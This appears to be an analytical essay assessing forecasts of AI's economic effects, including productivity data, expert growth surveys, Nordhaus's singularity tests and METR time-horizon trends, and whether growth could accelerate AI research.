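Data revisions alone can determine whether a productivity forecast appears correct. Fortune (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of US job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference is about 0.25 per cent of the roughly 160 million US payroll jobs. If the output figures didn't change, growth in output per worker was a quarter of a percentage point higher than previously estimated. That is over three times the yearly productivity gain that Acemoglu expects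 from AI. A forecast of productivity growth should therefore name the data release it will be judged against.

The comparison with earlier years can also mislead. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares growth through 2025 with growth in 2013–2019. Output grew at nearly the same rate in both periods, but labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the later one. New technology could have reduced the need for workers, but firms may also have been shedding staff they had kept on through the pandemic. Capital input grew more slowly too, which CSIS finds hard to reconcile with the technological explanation.

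Faster productivity growth, whatever its cause, does not speed up the growth of an AI research budget tied to GDP unless output also grows faster. Suppose output grows 2.5 per cent a year throughout, while growth in hours worked falls from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent. Growth in output per hour rises from about 1 to 2.3 per cent, but the research budget grows no faster than before.

A forecast also needs a deadline for the gains to appear. Torsten Slok, who saw no sign of AI in the economic data in February 2026, wrote that there might be a J-curve, with gains arriving later, but added "Maybe not". Without a deadline, any disappointing figure can be explained as the early part of a J-curve.

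### Fourteen growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of the extra growth that AI would bring. They include forecasts by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The table gives a selection.

| Forecast | What it covers | Growth from AI, per year | When to score it |
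|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP over ten years | 0.07 points | 2034 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US productivity and GDP by 2035 | 0.15 points | 2035 |
| IMF, 2025 | European productivity over five years | 0.2 points | 2030 |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity in countries such as the US and UK over ten years | 0.4–1.3 points | 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity over ten years after widespread adoption | 1.5 points | No fixed date |
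| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | US productivity over ten years | 2.8 points | 2033 |
| *GATE*, 2025 | World output by 2035 | 30% total growth | 2035 |

Much of the spread comes from comparing different things. TFP growth is smaller than the labour productivity growth it leads to, and *GATE*'s 30 per cent is the whole growth rate, not an addition to it. Some entries are not really forecasts. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, then calculated the effects on output and inflation. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, has said that he doesn't personally predict 30 per cent growth over the next ten years.

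*GATE*'s default run is the easiest to check because its early years have already passed. In that run, AI investment reaches about $25 trillion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $448 billion on fixed assets that year, less than 2 per cent of the run's figure. The default run has therefore failed as a prediction, but this doesn't show what growth would have followed if the world had invested $25 trillion.

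US productivity has grown more slowly than Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek projected. They started from growth of 1.5 per cent a year, added an 18 per cent gain from AI over ten years, and added another point a year for faster innovation. Spread evenly, these add up to about 4.3 per cent a year. US output per hour has grown by an average of about 2.2 per cent a year since 2019. If it grew at that rate from May 2023, it would now have to grow by more than 5 per cent a year until 2033 to catch up. The gains could still arrive late, but growth would have to accelerate sharply soon.

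Nobody can check the Goldman Sachs forecast yet, because it covers the ten years after AI is widely adopted. In the bank's account, past productivity booms started when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. The ten years haven't started by the Census Bureau's count, in which about a fifth of US firms use AI, but they may have by the Atlanta Federal Reserve's survey of executives, which found that 78 per cent of the workforce had an employer that used AI in late 2025.

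The smallest forecasts have clear dates, but the effects they predict are too small to find in national data. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 points a year is a fraction of an ordinary revision to the growth statistics, so even in 2034 they will not show whether he was right. Researchers can check the assumptions about AI use instead. By the second quarter of 2026, workers were using generative AI in 6.3 per cent of their hours, already more than the 4.6 per cent of work that Acemoglu expected AI to affect over the decade. Penn Wharton assumed that 40 to 50 per cent of workers would use generative AI by the end of its first decade, and the share had reached 41 per cent by late 2025. AI use appears to have spread faster than either forecast assumed. The growth forecasts could still be about right if each use produces less than assumed.

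Recent data on total factor productivity (TFP) fit almost any of the moderate forecasts. The newsletter article *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* gives US TFP growth of 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. TFP growth fell while AI use rose, but it is too erratic for two years of data to show that AI had no effect.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts that are much easier to score in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute project. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. About 3 per cent of the experts they contacted completed it.

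Participants first predicted growth given everything they believed about the future, then predicted it again assuming each of three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but participants could assume that employers would be slow to use it.

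The table gives median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts forecast nearly the same growth for the 2020s. By the late 2040s, the AI experts expect rapid progress to bring growth almost 2 percentage points higher than the economists do, but no group's median is close to 30 per cent. Some people in the industry have publicly suggested much higher growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. The survey included only 27 people from AI companies and may have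 missed those with the most extreme views.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. They most often cited slow adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little to growth. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards it.

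If the economists are right, economic growth will speed up AI research very little this decade. If GDP grows by 3.3 per cent a year instead of 2.5 per cent, it will be about 4 per cent larger after five years. If AI budgets rise in proportion and computing triples every year, the extra money brings a milestone forward by about 13 days.

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, not about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for more than 80 per cent. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3 per cent.

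The 0.3 per cent is low partly because these economists expect even rapid AI progress to have a modest effect on growth. Suppose one of them gives rapid progress a 7 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. If both think it would add 1 point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points, whereas if both thought it would add 25 points, their forecasts would differ by more than 3. Participants may also have imagined different levels of AI within the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

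Even so, Karger and colleagues make the stronger argument. In *GATE*, growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI does only 30 per cent of tasks, whereas the median economist expects growth of only 3.3 per cent when AI can do most of them. Better evidence about AI's abilities would do little to narrow that gap. In a related survey in February 2026, experts gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

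Researchers can score the GDP forecasts for 2025–29 early in 2030, but they can check the forecast for generative AI use sooner. Economists expected people to use generative AI in 10.1 per cent of work hours by 2030. They expected 8.0 per cent if AI progress was slow, 12.9 per cent if it was moderate and 24.2 per cent if it was rapid. That share rose from an estimated 3.35 per cent in 2024 to 6.3 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach about 12 or 13 per cent by 2030, close to the moderate forecast. The 2024 estimate is the midpoint of a wide range, so the true pace could be quite different.

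### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of runaway growth in data from before generative AI. His model assumes that people and "information capital" (computers and software) produce everything. Whether growth runs away depends on how easily firms can replace one with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

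If the elasticity is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of costs as it gets cheaper. Eventually output depends almost entirely on machines that the economy can make, and growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital's share shrinks and slow growth in the number of workers limits economic growth. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Capital's share of income rises long before that, so it should give an early warning.

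The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests Nordhaus proposed and adds other measures. Its results are updated to 1 July 2026.

| Sign of approaching runaway growth | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Left out: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
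| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Left out: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth | No | Left out: hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extrapolated the two rising shares and found that growth would take off in about a century.

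Of the 12 measures that Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows, six are neutral, four are mild evidence of a transformation and two are strong evidence. The researchers see no decisive evidence overall. The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets. Both are weaker evidence about AI than their ratings suggest, because the researchers compare each measure with a range of values centred on its trend level in 2010, without extending the trend past that year. If a share was already rising by 0.3 points a year before 2010 and kept rising at that rate, it would be almost 5 points above its 2010 level by 2026. It could then count as strong evidence, even though its growth didn't change when generative AI arrived. The researchers chose this method because a long-lasting trend towards capital could itself be part of the transformation,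 but the method can't show whether AI has changed the trend.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now classifies real interest rates as mild evidence of a singularity, after classifying them as neutral in an earlier edition. Borrowing to build data centres could also raise real interest rates, so the new classification should not change a forecast much.

The share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital may be the most informative measure of feedback through computer hardware, though Nordhaus did not use it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates this share by counting wages and profits across the whole supply chain. If machines could build chips and computers with no human labour, it would be 100 per cent. So far it has been flat or falling slightly, which suggests that the industry is not yet close to machines reproducing themselves.

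### Task length and computing

Whitfill and colleagues predicted that growth in the time horizon, METR's measure of task length, would be proportional to growth in computing. Over 2019–2025 as a whole the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled faster. The table shows how quickly computing would have to grow, by their estimates, to produce various doubling times.

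| Time horizon doubles every | Yearly growth in computing required |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about 4-fold |
| 5 months | 6.5-fold |
| 4 months | 10-fold |
| 3 months | 23-fold |

Computing for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total computing grew 2.2-fold. Neither rate is fast enough to produce a doubling time of three or four months. The computing figures are rough, since Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them, but an error large enough to change that conclusion is unlikely.

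AI's help with research, which the main version of the model leaves out, could be part of the explanation. In another version, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, who made up about two thirds of research input by one estimate for OpenAI. If computing quadruples every year, research labour in that version would have to grow about 75-fold a year to keep the time horizon doubling every four months. OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so AI would have to supply nearly all of the increase.

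AI's help doesn't explain the timing well in 2024. Even in early 2025, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The case for AI's help is much stronger from late 2025, when, by METR's estimate, the pace of progress at Anthropic nearly doubled, mainly because of AI rather than faster growth in training computing. Strict proportionality therefore seems not to have held at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a much smaller speed-up in 2026 seems to have been too low.

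A change in training methods is a better explanation for the start of the acceleration. In late 2024, AI companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. They trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are right. Such a change could make the time horizon grow unusually fast for a while without making research permanently faster. For example, if the time horizon doubled every four months for two years and then every seven months again, it would end up about six times as long as on the old trend and stay about 18 months ahead of it.

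Time-horizon estimates become less reliable as AI improves. Long tasks are expensive to create because researchers have to pay skilled people to complete them, so a test may include only a few. If it has only ten tasks longer than a working day, one extra success raises the success rate on them by 10 percentage points and can lengthen the estimated time horizon considerably. Such errors could exaggerate or hide progress, but they can't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR measured with a different index.

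Most likely, new training methods started the acceleration and AI's help has since become important, at least at Anthropic. If so, the delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast from a slowdown in computing are probably too long, because AI could make up for some of the missing chips.

### Readings to watch

The pace of AI progress and the time horizon are evidence about AI's direct help with research. The other measures below concern money and the wider economy, and could stay weak for years while AI research accelerates. The work-hour and TFP figures come from the economists' forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

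| Reading | Evidence for strong feedback | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress when training computing grows steadily | Keeps rising through 2027, at several companies | Falls back towards the pace of 2023–2025 |
| Time horizon on a new set of longer tasks | Doubling time keeps shortening without faster growth in computing | Doubling time returns to about seven months |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps tripling every year, and research computing grows faster as a result | Slows, or pays mainly for serving customers |
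| Work hours in which people use AI, 2030 | About 24% | About 8% |
| Average US TFP growth, 2025–29 | 2% or more | About 1% |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics | Rises well above its range before 2019 | Stays flat |
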